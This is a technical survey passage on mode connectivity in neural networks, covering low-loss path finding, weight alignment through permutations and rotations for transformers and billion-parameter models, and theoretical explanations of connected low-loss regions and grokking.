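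To connect a network P with larger weights to a network D with smaller ones, the second algorithm shrinks P until its layers have the same variances as D's. The first algorithm then moves the shrunken network to D. Tian and colleagues tested this on Deep Layer Aggregation (DLA), an image network that combines features from many depths. They trained the two networks with different learning rates and with weight decays of 0.0001 and 0.0005. Training accuracy stayed high along the whole path. They ran similar tests on ResNet18 and on a Compact Convolutional Transformer (CCT).

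Moving away from the origin often makes the gradients explode. Because a path can be followed in either direction, starting from the network with the larger weights avoids this, provided its variance is larger in every layer.

In a longer ResNet18 run, the algorithm kept the loss low at first-layer variances smaller than ordinary training could reach with a higher weight decay. It did less well on LeNet-5, which has no normalisation layers. Shrinking the weights there weakened the output, and training accuracy dropped markedly.

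### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments used ResNet18, DLA and CCT on CIFAR-10. For each architecture, Tian and colleagues connected at least ten pairs of networks trained from different seeds with identical settings. The training loss stayed below 0.1 on every path, and the loss curves looked much the same across pairs. They conjecture from this consistency that all such networks lie in a single connected region.

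They also found paths for LeNet-5, VGG-11, DenseNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet, RegNet and ShuffleNet. On CIFAR-100, they repeated the ResNet18 and DLA experiments three times each. They ran each of the other experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet10, a ten-class dataset, only once.

With more tuning and computation, Tian and colleagues kept the training loss below 0.006 along a ResNet18 path, compared with about 0.04 in the main runs. Part of the improvement may come from training the end networks for 140 epochs instead of 30. They compare their 0.006 with AutoNEB's published 0.0324, but that figure is for ResNet20, which despite its name is a much smaller network than ResNet18.

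The direct comparison on one pair is more informative. Tian and colleagues tried AutoNEB on pairs drawn from nearly 40 CCT networks and picked a pair it failed to connect. Low-Loss Path Finding connected this pair with a maximum training loss of 0.3, which is better than AutoNEB but three times the limit of 0.1 that held in the main experiments. We can't tell from one pair, chosen because AutoNEB failed on it, how often either method succeeds.

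The algorithm produces a sequence of separate networks, so the loss could still rise between them. Tian and colleagues measured the training loss at 50 points on the line between each pair of consecutive networks along a CCT path, and it stayed low. A check on ResNet18 with CIFAR-100 gave the same result. A problem could have gone unnoticed in the main plots, because they show the average loss over the last training batches, before the final rescaling, not the loss of Pi+1 itself.

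Without the algorithm's training steps, the loss on ResNet18 rose above 4. Without rescaling, it reached only about 0.2, which is higher than the usual 0.04 but far below the barrier on a straight line. Rescaling thus makes the path flatter, while training and moving the layers in phases let the network avoid the high barrier. The second algorithm also needs its training steps, without which the loss rose above 0.2 for ResNet18 and above 0.8 for CCT.

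The algorithm controls only the training loss. On ResNet18, the test loss rose along the path while the training loss stayed low, so some of the networks in between do worse on new images than the networks at the two ends. A change in a network's explanation along such a path might be partly due to this drop in performance.

The path also stops short of its target. If each round covers 0.1% of the remaining distance, 5,000 rounds still leave 0.7% of the original distance, even if training never pushes the network back. In the main experiments, the final distance in each layer was below 0.1. A short straight line can complete the path if the loss stays low along that line.

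Computing a ResNet18 path took 21 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, and a CCT path took 24. The group estimates that the ResNet18 path needs the equivalent of at least 3,584 epochs of training. The end networks in the main experiments needed 30 epochs each, so the path takes as much computation as training about 120 of them.

### Diffusion and image-text models

In August 2026, Yao and colleagues extended the method to two models that are not classifiers. The first was a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new images from pure noise. They trained it on Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs. The second was NanoCLIP, a small model that learns to map matching images and captions to similar vectors. They trained it on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. For each model, they connected one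 pair of networks trained from different seeds.

Both models needed a new layer order. The DDPM reduces the resolution of its internal image representation and then increases it, with direct connections between layers at the same resolution. Yao and colleagues start with the outermost layers on both sides and work inwards, in 39 stages. NanoCLIP has separate networks for images and text, so they add two blocks of the image network, then one layer of the text network, and repeat, so that the two networks change together.

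They also replaced SGD with Adam for the repairs. These models have many more weights than the earlier classifiers, and their end networks are farther apart. SGD often failed to bring the loss back down when the distance was large. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which helps when gradients differ greatly between parts of a model. Switching back to SGD raised NanoCLIP's training loss by up to a factor of 100.

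Adam helped the DDPM much less, with an average training loss of 0.024 compared with 0.030 for SGD. Layer order also made little difference. The average loss was 0.025 with the new order, only 0.002 higher with the ordinary order from input to output, and 0.031 when all layers moved at once. Yao and colleagues ran some of these comparisons over just part of the path. So there is good evidence that NanoCLIP needed Adam, but the DDPM results give little evidence that a diffusion model needs either Adam or the new layer order.

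With the full method, the training loss stayed below 0.04 for the DDPM and below 0.09 for NanoCLIP, while with AutoNEB it reached 0.17 and 6.69. Some of the difference could come from tuning, because AutoNEB's learning rate started at 0.001, ten times the rate used for the new method's repairs on NanoCLIP and a thousand times the rate used on the DDPM. Computing the new paths took 59 hours for the DDPM and 77 hours for NanoCLIP on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card.

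In several layers, the distance to the target fell at least tenfold but did not reach zero. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the layers' different sizes. For the DDPM, they also measured the loss along the straight line from the last network on the path to the target. The two networks were closely aligned, with cosine similarities concentrated near 1, but the loss between them rose to 0.038, compared with a maximum of 0.034 on the earlier part of the path. The pair still counts as connected at a threshold of 0.04, but this rise suggests that the low-loss region is narrow in some directions even close to a trained network.

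The DDPM path was much less flat on new images. Its test loss reached 0.15, not far below AutoNEB's 0.18, before falling to about 0.04 at the end. Yao and colleagues also had 41 networks from the path, including both ends, generate 1,000 images each. They scored the images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. The networks between the ends generally produced worse images by this measure than the ends did, even though their training loss was about the same.

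## Aligning two networks so that a straight line connects them

Curve training and Low-Loss Path Finding keep both networks' weights fixed and search for a path around the barrier. Alignment instead changes one network's weights, without changing the function it computes, and then connects the two networks with a straight line. How well this can work depends on which such changes the architecture allows.

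### Rewritings that leave the function unchanged

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W2·φ(W1·x + b1) + b2, where φ applies the same nonlinear function to every hidden unit. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by P reorders its entries. Now replace the weights with

W1′ = P·W1, b1′ = P·b1, W2′ = W2·Pᵀ

The permutation P reorders the hidden signals. Since φ applies the same function to each unit, φ(Pz) = Pφ(z), and the Pᵀ in the next layer undoes the reordering, so the network's output is unchanged for every input. A layer with 512 hidden units has 512! such orders, a number with 1,167 digits.

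*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this. Any invertible matrix S can replace P, with S⁻¹ in the next layer, as long as φ(Sz) = Sφ(z). For GELU, a common nonlinear function in transformers, only permutations satisfy this condition. ReLU also allows positive rescaling, so one can, for example, double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. Where no nonlinear function separates two layers, any invertible S works, and a transformer has several such places.

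One of them is inside the attention head. If X holds the input with one row per position, the head's scores are X·WQ·WKᵀ·Xᵀ, up to a constant factor. For any invertible matrix M, replace WQ with WQ·M and WK with WK·M⁻ᵀ, the transpose of the inverse. The scores become

X·WQ·M·(WK·M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ·Xᵀ = X·WQ·M·M⁻¹·WKᵀ·Xᵀ = X·WQ·WKᵀ·Xᵀ

so the attention pattern does not change. The matrix WV that produces the values and the matrix WO that carries them to the output have the same freedom, because only their product matters. The heads of a layer can also trade places, since the layer adds up their outputs.

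Averaging two networks' weights without accounting for this freedom can ruin the merged network. Suppose each query and key has just one entry, and the query and key weights are both 1 in network A and both −1 in network B. The product of the two weights is 1 in each network, so the heads behave identically. But the averaged weights are both 0, so the merged head attends equally to every position.

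Every block of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector at each position. We can rotate this stream without changing the network's output if we multiply every matrix that writes to it by an orthogonal matrix G, which preserves lengths and angles, and have every matrix that reads from it first apply Gᵀ. All the blocks must use the same G because they share the stream. Normalisation is the only nonlinear step between writing and reading, so rotating a vector before normalisation must give the same result as rotating it afterwards. RMSNorm meets this condition when it has no separate gain for each coordinate, because it divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length. Therefore RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)·G.

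Real models often have gains, but one can move these into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, and a rotation would change that mean. Centring everything written to the stream makes the subtraction unnecessary and turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. The converted network computes the same function but has a slightly different architecture. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, therefore call connectivity between converted networks a variant of linear mode connectivity.

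Positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token stands in the text, can restrict M. Sinusoidal encodings add a fixed vector to each input before attention. WQ and WKᵀ still multiply each other directly, so M can be any invertible matrix. Rotary encodings, now standard in large language models, put a rotation between them. The score between positions m and n becomes

xm·WQ·R(m−n)·WKᵀ·xnᵀ

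and M cancels only if it commutes with every rotation R. These rotations turn the entries of a query in pairs, each pair at its own speed. M must therefore also act on each pair separately, by rotating and scaling it. For queries with 64 entries, this cuts the free numbers in M from 4,096 to 64. The value side keeps its full freedom. Tran and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional weights, these rewritings and the reordering of heads are the only ones that preserve the function of an attention layer with rotary encodings.

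### The permutation conjecture and Git Re-Basin

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that the barriers between sufficiently wide networks trained with SGD come from differences in the order of their hidden units. If the units were suitably reordered, the straight line between two such networks would, with high probability, have almost no barrier.

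*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* separates weaker and stronger versions of the claim. In the weak version, every pair of networks has a reordering that removes the barrier between them. In the strong version, each network has a single order that removes its barriers with all the others at once. Removing barriers one pair at a time supports only the weak version.

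Testing even the weak version requires a way to search the possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* introduced three algorithms for this. Weight matching uses no data. For one hidden layer, it looks for the P that maximises

⟨W1A, P·W1B⟩ + ⟨W2A, W2B·Pᵀ⟩

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the products. Reordering doesn't change the overall size of B's weights, so the P with the highest total also brings the two networks as close together as possible.

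For example, suppose A's two units have incoming and outgoing weights (1, 2) and (3, −1), and B's have (2.9, −1.1) and (1.1, 1.9). Keeping B's order gives scores of 0.7 and 1.4 for the two pairs, totalling 2.1. Swapping B's units gives 4.9 and 9.8, totalling 14.7, so the algorithm swaps them. With hundreds of units, trying every order is infeasible, but standard methods for the assignment problem (pairing the members of two groups to get the highest total score) find the optimum quickly. In a deep network, the best order for one layer depends on the orders chosen for its neighbours, and no efficient exact method is known, so the algorithm solves one layer at a time with the others fixed and repeats until nothing changes.

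Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs, as Tatro and colleagues did before training their curves. The third algorithm searches directly for a permutation that lowers the loss of the merged network. A permutation cannot change by a small amount, so the program keeps a matrix of adjustable numbers and rounds it to the nearest permutation whenever it evaluates the network. It then updates the matrix as if the rounding had not happened, which is called a straight-through estimator.

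With these methods, *Git Re-Basin* reached a barrier of zero between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. According to Theus and colleagues, these ResNets used LayerNorm instead of the usual batch normalisation, and *REPAIR* later extended the result to batch normalisation by recomputing the merged network's statistics. *Git Re-Basin* also contains a counterexample to the single-basin conjecture, which therefore can't hold for every network and training set-up.

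*Do We Really Need Permutations?* finds that very wide networks need no reordering if the softmax temperature is recalibrated. The temperature divides the output scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Averaging weights can leave a network underconfident, and changing the temperature can then greatly lower its loss without changing the predicted classes. A wide layer does give alignment more possible orders to choose from, but because very wide networks can be connected without reordering, a low barrier between aligned wide networks is weak evidence that the alignment found matching units.

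### Vision transformers and a small GPT-2

Aligning transformers with permutations alone had left barriers between them. Theus and colleagues also rotated the residual stream, and reported the first straight lines with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models.

Their version of weight matching first finds the rotation. It collects the weights along A's residual stream in a matrix RA and those along B's in RB, then chooses the orthogonal G that minimises ‖RA − RB·G‖². This problem has an exact solution. The algorithm then matches the heads of each layer by comparing the products WQ·WKᵀ and WV·WO, which do not depend on the arbitrary choice of M. Finally, it matches the units in the feed-forward layers.

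Learned matching starts from this solution and improves it by adjusting the rotation and the permutations with gradient descent. At each step, it applies the current rewriting to B, mixes the result with A in a random proportion between 40:60 and 60:40, and computes the gradient of the mixture's loss on a batch of training data. The trained weights of A and B never change, and every rewriting of B that it tries computes the same function as B.

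The vision transformers and the two GPT-2-style models all had six layers with eight heads each. The group trained the vision transformers from four seeds per dataset, and the GPT-2-style models on BookCorpus, a collection of books. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
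| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the rotation. With the residual stream restricted to reordering, learned matching did about as well as weight matching. Allowing rotations removed the remaining barrier for the vision transformers and about three quarters of it for GPT-2. The remaining GPT-2 barrier of 0.41 is still far above the noise, so calling those models linearly connected would overstate the result.

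Learning changed the alignment less than these numbers suggest. The permutations from weight matching stayed essentially the same, and the rotation needed only small corrections. But the starting point mattered a great deal. On CIFAR-10, the barrier disappeared within one or two passes through the data when learning started from weight matching, but remained after 15 passes when it didn't.

Theus and colleagues also aligned vision transformers of different widths, with 256 and 512 entries in the residual stream. A rectangular version of G can embed the smaller network in the larger space without changing the function it computes. They describe the result as a zero-loss path, but they obtained it by shifting the mixture towards the larger model. The loss rose noticeably near the smaller model, so the full line between the two still has a barrier.

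Another variant used soft permutations instead, which let a unit of B correspond to a blend of several units. This often improved the network at the midpoint. But a soft permutation generally changes B's function, so the line no longer ends at a network equivalent to the original B.

### Models with billions of weights

In June 2026, Li and Shen's *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* applied learned matching to publicly available models. Their two main changes were to also learn the matrices inside each head, which Theus and colleagues had left out, and to rewrite both networks so that each moves towards the other. Their method, which they call dual learned matching, keeps the permutations from weight matching fixed and trains only the continuous rewritings, on mixtures of the two networks in every proportion from 0 to 1.

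Their language models came mostly from Pythia, a family of open models trained on a large text collection called the Pile. They aligned these on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and the vision transformers on ImageNet. The barriers below are measured on the same datasets, relative to the mean of the two networks' losses.

| Alignment | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
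|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.57 | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.50 | 6.48 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching (Theus) | 2.00 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Improved, one network rewritten | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Improved, both networks rewritten | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Rewriting both networks gives no more freedom than rewriting one. If GA and GB rotate the two residual streams, rotating B alone by GB·GAᵀ produces a line of networks with exactly the same functions. The same argument covers the other rewritings, so the lower barriers in the last row must come from an easier optimisation. Rewriting only one network already gave most of the improvement over the older learned matching. In Pythia-160M, leaving out the value-side matrices raised the barrier from 0.18 to 0.37. Leaving out the query-side matrices did not change it, possibly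 because Pythia's rotary encodings restrict that side.

The barrier between two Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights each fell from 3.74 to 0.18. Between two OLMo models with about 7 billion weights each, it fell from 8.10 to 1.53, which is still large. ImageNet accuracy stayed at or above 69.4% along the line between two ViT-Large models, which scored 85.8% and 83.0%.

The Pythia barriers look smaller than they are because the alignment also adapts the models to WikiText. For Pythia-1B, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is 17.7 at one end of the line, drops to 13.0 a tenth of the way along, and rises to 22.3 at the midpoint before falling again. The published barrier of 0.23 is the rise in loss from the ends to the midpoint. Measured from the low point, the rise is 0.54.

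The end networks can't improve during alignment, since the rewritings preserve their functions, but every network between them can. For Pythia-1B, the program adjusts about ten million numbers in the rotation and the value-side matrices alone, judging by the published dimensions, and it does so over hundreds of millions of tokens. Some of the low loss in the middle may therefore come from this extra training on WikiText rather than from any similarity between the original models.

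Other tasks support this suspicion. On SciQ, which has multiple-choice science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9%, the aligned mixture 64.4% and the unaligned mixture 35.5%. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense with two options per question, the same three models scored 71.0%, 56.4% and 54.4%, so the aligned mixture was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Alignment preserved some of what the models had learned, but much less than the WikiText barrier implies.

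It is also unclear how independent the pairs were. In each Pythia pair, one model learned from the full Pile and the other from a version without duplicates, and Li and Shen do not say whether the starting weights differed. In each pair of vision transformers, one model was pretrained on a larger set of images. These differences in data make the test harder in one respect, but they do not replace a test with different seeds.

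Tran and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about large datasets. They reset some layers of a trained transformer to new random weights several times, retraining only those layers each time. Alignment reliably produced low barriers when they reset just the first attention layer, but when they reset the whole model, it did so only on small datasets and failed on ImageNet, WikiText-103 and two other large text collections.

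Their method aligns weights without looking at the loss, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Weight matching also barely helped Li and Shen's models, and for Pythia-410M it raised the barrier. In both papers, matching by weights alone seems to be limited in the same way. It is still unknown whether a better alignment exists in the cases where Tran and colleagues failed, and they acknowledge that no known method can certify that a matching is the best possible.

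In their experiments on small vision and text models with a retrained first attention layer, reordering the heads alone left between 62% and 91% of the original loss barrier. Also aligning the matrices within each head reduced the barrier to about 7–11% of its original size.

### Giving each unit a fixed identity

Another way to remove the barrier is to stop the units from changing places in the first place. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study networks whose weight matrices have a built-in part that training cannot change:

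Weff = F + D⊙W

W holds the trainable weights, which start from different random values in each run. F and D are the same in every run, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. If F is large and differs between units, each unit has a built-in bias towards certain features. The same feature should then end up in the same unit in every run, a property the paper calls neuron identifiability.

For example, suppose two units read the same input, and each unit's total weight is a fixed weight plus a trainable one. The fixed weights are 5 and −5, and the task needs one total weight of 4 and one of −4. Giving 4 to the first unit and −4 to the second requires trainable weights of −1 and 1, whose squares sum to 2. The opposite assignment requires −9 and 9, whose squares sum to 162. Training tends to find small trainable weights, especially with weight decay, so nearly every run should end with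 the first assignment.

Making the units formally different does not by itself lower the barrier. If F is set to zero and D cuts a different set of connections from each unit, no reordering of the units preserves the architecture exactly. But a unit that is not connected to one pixel can often get the same information from correlated pixels nearby, so two units with different connections can still swap roles with little effect on performance. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, such networks had high barriers without alignment, much like ordinary ones. With a large F, the barrier became low for the digit networks and fell somewhat for the ResNets.

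The method also works less well when inputs vary in only a few directions, because many units then have nearly the same fixed weights along those directions and can again be swapped with little effect. Bürgin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with networks of 64 hidden units. Accuracy at the midpoint fell by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in two dimensions, by 15.7 with eight and by 6.1 with 32. They used only two pairs of networks per setting.

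A large F also makes it safer to average the weights. A relu unit is nonlinear only where its input crosses zero. If the fixed part dominates, corresponding units in the two networks switch on for nearly the same inputs, so averaging their weights comes close to averaging their outputs. But training then has less influence over what each unit computes, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer relu network dominated by its fixed weights cannot approximate certain functions well. The low barriers also come from networks that share a large part of their weights by design, so they are weak evidence about ordinary networks trained from separate seeds.

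### Does the line reach the original network?

Alignment connects A to a transformed copy of B rather than to B as trained. The definition in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) explicitly requires a straight line between A and a permuted network that is functionally equivalent to B.

The copy gives the same output as the original B for every input, so anyone who wants to merge two networks or compare their behaviour can use it instead. But a path from A to the original B needs a second piece, from the copy back to B, and the loss has to stay low there too.

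For a rotation, this piece always exists. One can rotate the residual stream in small steps, adjusting the matrices that read from it each time, until the copy becomes the original. Every network along the way computes the same function, so the loss stays constant, though the path is usually curved in weight space. This method doesn't work for a reflection, because no continuous series of rotations turns an object into its mirror image. Weight matching can return either a rotation or a reflection, so Li and Shen's implementation allows for both.

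The matrices inside attention heads behave similarly. In the earlier example with one-entry queries, M has to go from 1 to −1, so it must pass through 0, where it has no inverse and the rewriting fails. With two entries, changing both signs is a half-turn, which M can make gradually while staying invertible. In general, M can reach the identity continuously without losing its inverse if its determinant is positive. Rotary encodings allow far fewer choices of M, but all of them meet this condition because each block only rotates and scales.

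Permutations of hidden units don't in general offer such a path. There are finitely many orders, and a matrix halfway between two permutations is not a permutation. Using it to rewrite a layer changes the network's function. A path from the copy to B must therefore pass through networks that compute a different function, and whether their loss stays low depends on the network and the task. In the two-unit network at the start, no path between the two orders kept the loss low until a third unit was available.

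Networks without nonlinear activations are an exception, since every invertible matrix preserves their function. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) treats the case where the weight matrices are square and invertible. In that case, a reordering made of an even number of swaps has a positive determinant, so it can be done continuously at constant loss. An odd number of swaps can move the network to a disconnected part of the set of minima.

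The formal version of the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues would also imply a path between ordinary networks A and B. It requires the reordered copy of each network to connect by a straight line to every network in the set, including the original. One straight line would then connect A to its reordered copy, and another would connect that copy to B. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* calls this consequence curious and suggests that weaker definitions better capture the conjecture's intended meaning.

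The alignments of Theus and colleagues and of Li and Shen both reorder heads and feed-forward units, so their straight lines connect A to a reordered copy of B rather than to the original B. If a low-loss curve also joins A to the original B, as Tian and colleagues found for small image classifiers, then a successful alignment implies that B connects to its reordered copy through A. Neither transformer paper provides such a curve for its language models.

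## Why low-loss regions are connected, and what shape they have

In a network with more units than it needs, many weights can change without affecting the output. Most explanations of mode connectivity rely on this spare capacity. The two-unit network that computes f(x) = x has no spare capacity, and no zero-loss path connects it to the copy with its units swapped.

### A path through one spare unit

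Adding a third unit, whose input weight w and output weight v both start at zero, makes the swap possible at zero loss. The swap takes seven moves, each along a straight line in weight space. The table gives (w, v) for each unit after each move.

| Move | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 1. Set unit 3's input weight to 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) |
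| 2. Shift output weight from unit 1 to unit 3 | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| 3. Turn unit 1 round | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| 4. Shift output weight from unit 2 to unit 1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 5. Turn unit 2 round | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 6. Shift output weight from unit 3 to unit 2 | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 7. Set unit 3's input weight back to 0 | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

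Moves 1, 3, 5 and 7 change the input weight of a unit whose output weight is zero, which has no effect on the output. The other moves shift output weight between two units with the same input weight. Halfway through move 2, for example, units 1 and 3 each contribute relu(x)/2, which adds up to the relu(x) that unit 1 contributed before. The network computes f(x) = x at every point on the path, so the loss stays at zero.

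Draxler and colleagues described a similar manoeuvre for a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A helper unit temporarily replaces one of the original units while that unit changes. They note that adding a layer of two units would also create a path.

A proof in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli, 2021) shows that a unit whose weights are all zero can trade places with any other unit in its layer in three straight-line moves, without changing the network's output. Swapping the zero unit with unit j, then with i, then with j again exchanges i and j. Repeating such exchanges can put the units in any order. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) uses this argument to connect all the reordered copies of a network. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter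 Spaces* (2025), one extra unit per layer is enough to do this for a tanh network that starts with no redundant units.

A network without a spare unit can still free one if the loss is allowed to rise. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) describes paths that raise the loss until two units in a layer become identical. One of the two is then redundant, and all the units in that layer can change places without raising the loss further. In the two-unit network, shrinking unit 2's output weight to zero raises the loss to 1/2, because the output for x = −1 is now 0. Unit 2 can then take over from unit 1, and unit 1 can reverse direction and grow its output weight back. The loss never exceeds 1/2 on this path, compared with 1 on the straight line. No path has a lower maximum, so the two networks are connected at a threshold of 1/2 but not at any lower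 one.

### When two different networks are connected

These paths join networks that compute the same function. Two networks trained from different seeds usually compute somewhat different functions, so joining them requires more spare capacity.

Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that the low-loss region is connected at every loss threshold if a layer has at least N + 1 units, where N is the number of training examples. With that many units, the lists of unit activations for the N examples can be linearly independent, so the next layer's weights can produce any outputs for those examples. In networks with a single hidden layer, N units can be too few. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the theorem requires a layer of at least 50,001 units, far wider than the image networks for which researchers have found paths. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* lists several related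 results, including a 2025 proof that the best solutions of a regularised network with one hidden layer form a connected set above a certain width.

*Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the condition on width with one on the trained networks. A network is ε-dropout stable if, for every hidden layer i, it is possible to keep only half or fewer of the units in each layer from i to the last hidden layer, multiply their outputs by a suitable factor, and raise the loss by at most ε. The name comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random units, but the networks need not have been trained that way.

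Their theorem covers relu networks with a loss that is convex in the network's output, such as cross-entropy. If θA and θB are both ε-dropout stable, some path φ between them satisfies

L(φ(t)) ≤ max(L(θA), L(θB)) + ε for every t

With one hidden layer, the construction runs as follows:

1. Move A's output weights in a straight line to those of its half-size version, which are zero for the units it can do without. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it never exceeds the larger of its two end values and rises by at most ε.
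2. The disconnected units no longer affect the output. Give them the input weights of the half of B that B needs.
3. Reduce the output weights of A's half to zero while raising those of B's half to their full values. The loss is again convex along this line.
4. A's units are now spare. Use them to put B's units in their original positions, then restore the rest of B by reversing the first step.

Halfway through step 3, the network contains half of A and half of B and averages their outputs. In a deeper network, the construction works backwards from the output layer, and the number of straight segments grows in proportion to the depth. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that ten segments are enough at any depth under a stronger assumption, roughly that noise added in one layer barely affects the later ones.

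For two VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout, loss reached 2.34 and accuracy fell as low as 10% along the straight line between them, while a path built on the theory kept the loss fairly low. Small three-layer networks for handwritten digits were fairly dropout stable even when trained without dropout. But VGG-11 networks trained without dropout were less dropout stable in their first few layers, so the theorem doesn't fully cover ordinary training.

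Nguyen and colleagues narrowed this gap by allowing the reduced network to be retrained. At each layer, they keep at least half the units and ask whether a small new network that takes those units' outputs as input can reach low loss. The new network uses only units discarded in later layers, and all its weights can be retrained. Along their path, the loss exceeds the largest of the original networks' losses and these retrained networks' losses by at most an arbitrarily small amount.

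Good intermediate features therefore reduce the width needed in later layers. If the last two hidden layers each have on the order of √N units, and their features meet some further conditions, the two networks are connected. For a task with K classes, if each layer's features still separate the classes linearly after the layer loses K units, each hidden layer needs only 2K units, or 20 for CIFAR-10. These results apply only to pairs of networks that meet the conditions, whereas the N + 1 theorem covers the whole low-loss region.

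In experiments on networks with two hidden layers, this bound came close to zero at about 200 units per layer for handwritten digits and 500 for CIFAR-10. Dropout stability needed about 2,000 units for the digits, and CIFAR-10 networks with 3,000 units were still far from it. Nguyen and colleagues also built a path along which the loss stayed near zero between two CIFAR-10 networks with five hidden layers of 500 units. The older construction gave a high loss for the same pair. None of these networks used dropout or other explicit regularisation.

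The theorems explain well why a path exists once the trained networks have the right properties. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown why SGD produces such networks. The theorems also don't explain why a chain with a single bend so often suffices, since the paths they construct have many segments and switch off large parts of the network.

Making a network much larger than its task requires does not guarantee that its best solutions are connected. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that for a network of any width, one can construct a dataset that a two-unit network fits perfectly but on which some of the larger network's best solutions are disconnected from one another. The dataset depends on the width, so the solutions of an even wider network might be connected on the same data.

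### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, set out in a 2009 book by Sumio Watanabe, gives a different reason to expect extended low-loss regions. Neural networks are singular models, meaning that some small changes in the weights leave the predictions unchanged, whereas in a regular model any small change near the best fit alters them. Where such changes exist, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in each direction, has no inverse.

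As a result, good solutions tend to form curves and surfaces instead of isolated points. In the two-unit network, the loss is zero whenever w1·v1 = 1, w2·v2 = 1, and w1 and w2 have opposite signs. These settings form surfaces in the four-dimensional weight space, as expected from the theory.

But there are two separate surfaces, one with w1 positive and one with w1 negative. The theory describes the shape of the solution set near a point and doesn't establish that distant parts of the set are connected. Yao and colleagues point out that it also doesn't provide an algorithm for joining two given networks.

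### Do all trained networks lie in one region?

After their experiments on image classifiers, Tian and colleagues conjectured that networks trained in the same way all lie in a single connected low-loss region. In October 2026, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues made this claim more precise for a small transformer that learns modular addition, in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. The transformer has two layers with four attention heads each. It learns to compute the remainder when x + y is divided by 97, and there are 97² = 9,409 possible questions.

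Researchers trained ten pairs of networks from independent starting weights and joined each pair with Low-Loss Path Finding, their layer-by-layer method. They report a maximum loss below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%, or at most 14 wrong answers out of 9,409, with little variation between runs. They conjecture that all weight settings with a loss of at most 0.0015 on the full dataset form a single connected region.

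The paths are much flatter than those for image classifiers and are good evidence that typical trained networks are connected on this task, but they are far from proving the conjecture. Suppose one training run in ten ended in a separate region. The two networks in a pair would then be in different regions with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance that this happened to none of ten pairs would be 0.82¹⁰, about 14%. Connecting ten separate pairs also doesn't show that all 20 networks share one region, since that would take at least 19 paths between them.

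The conjecture also covers every weight setting with low loss, including settings that training never reaches. Connecting more pairs of trained networks would make it less likely that training often ends in separate regions, but it can't rule out a separate low-loss region that SGD never enters. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that repeated success supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

Whether a low-loss region is connected can also depend on the loss threshold. The two-unit network has a connected pair at a threshold of 1/2 and a disconnected pair just below it. The new experiments don't show whether the modular-addition region stays connected at a threshold of, say, 0.0001.

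### Delayed generalisation

Tian and colleagues use low-loss regions to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. A training set and a validation set each define a low-loss region. Networks in the overlap do well on both sets, while networks in the rest of the training region do well only on the training set. On this account, grokking occurs when the two regions are misaligned, so the network first enters the part of the training region outside the overlap and reaches the overlap later.

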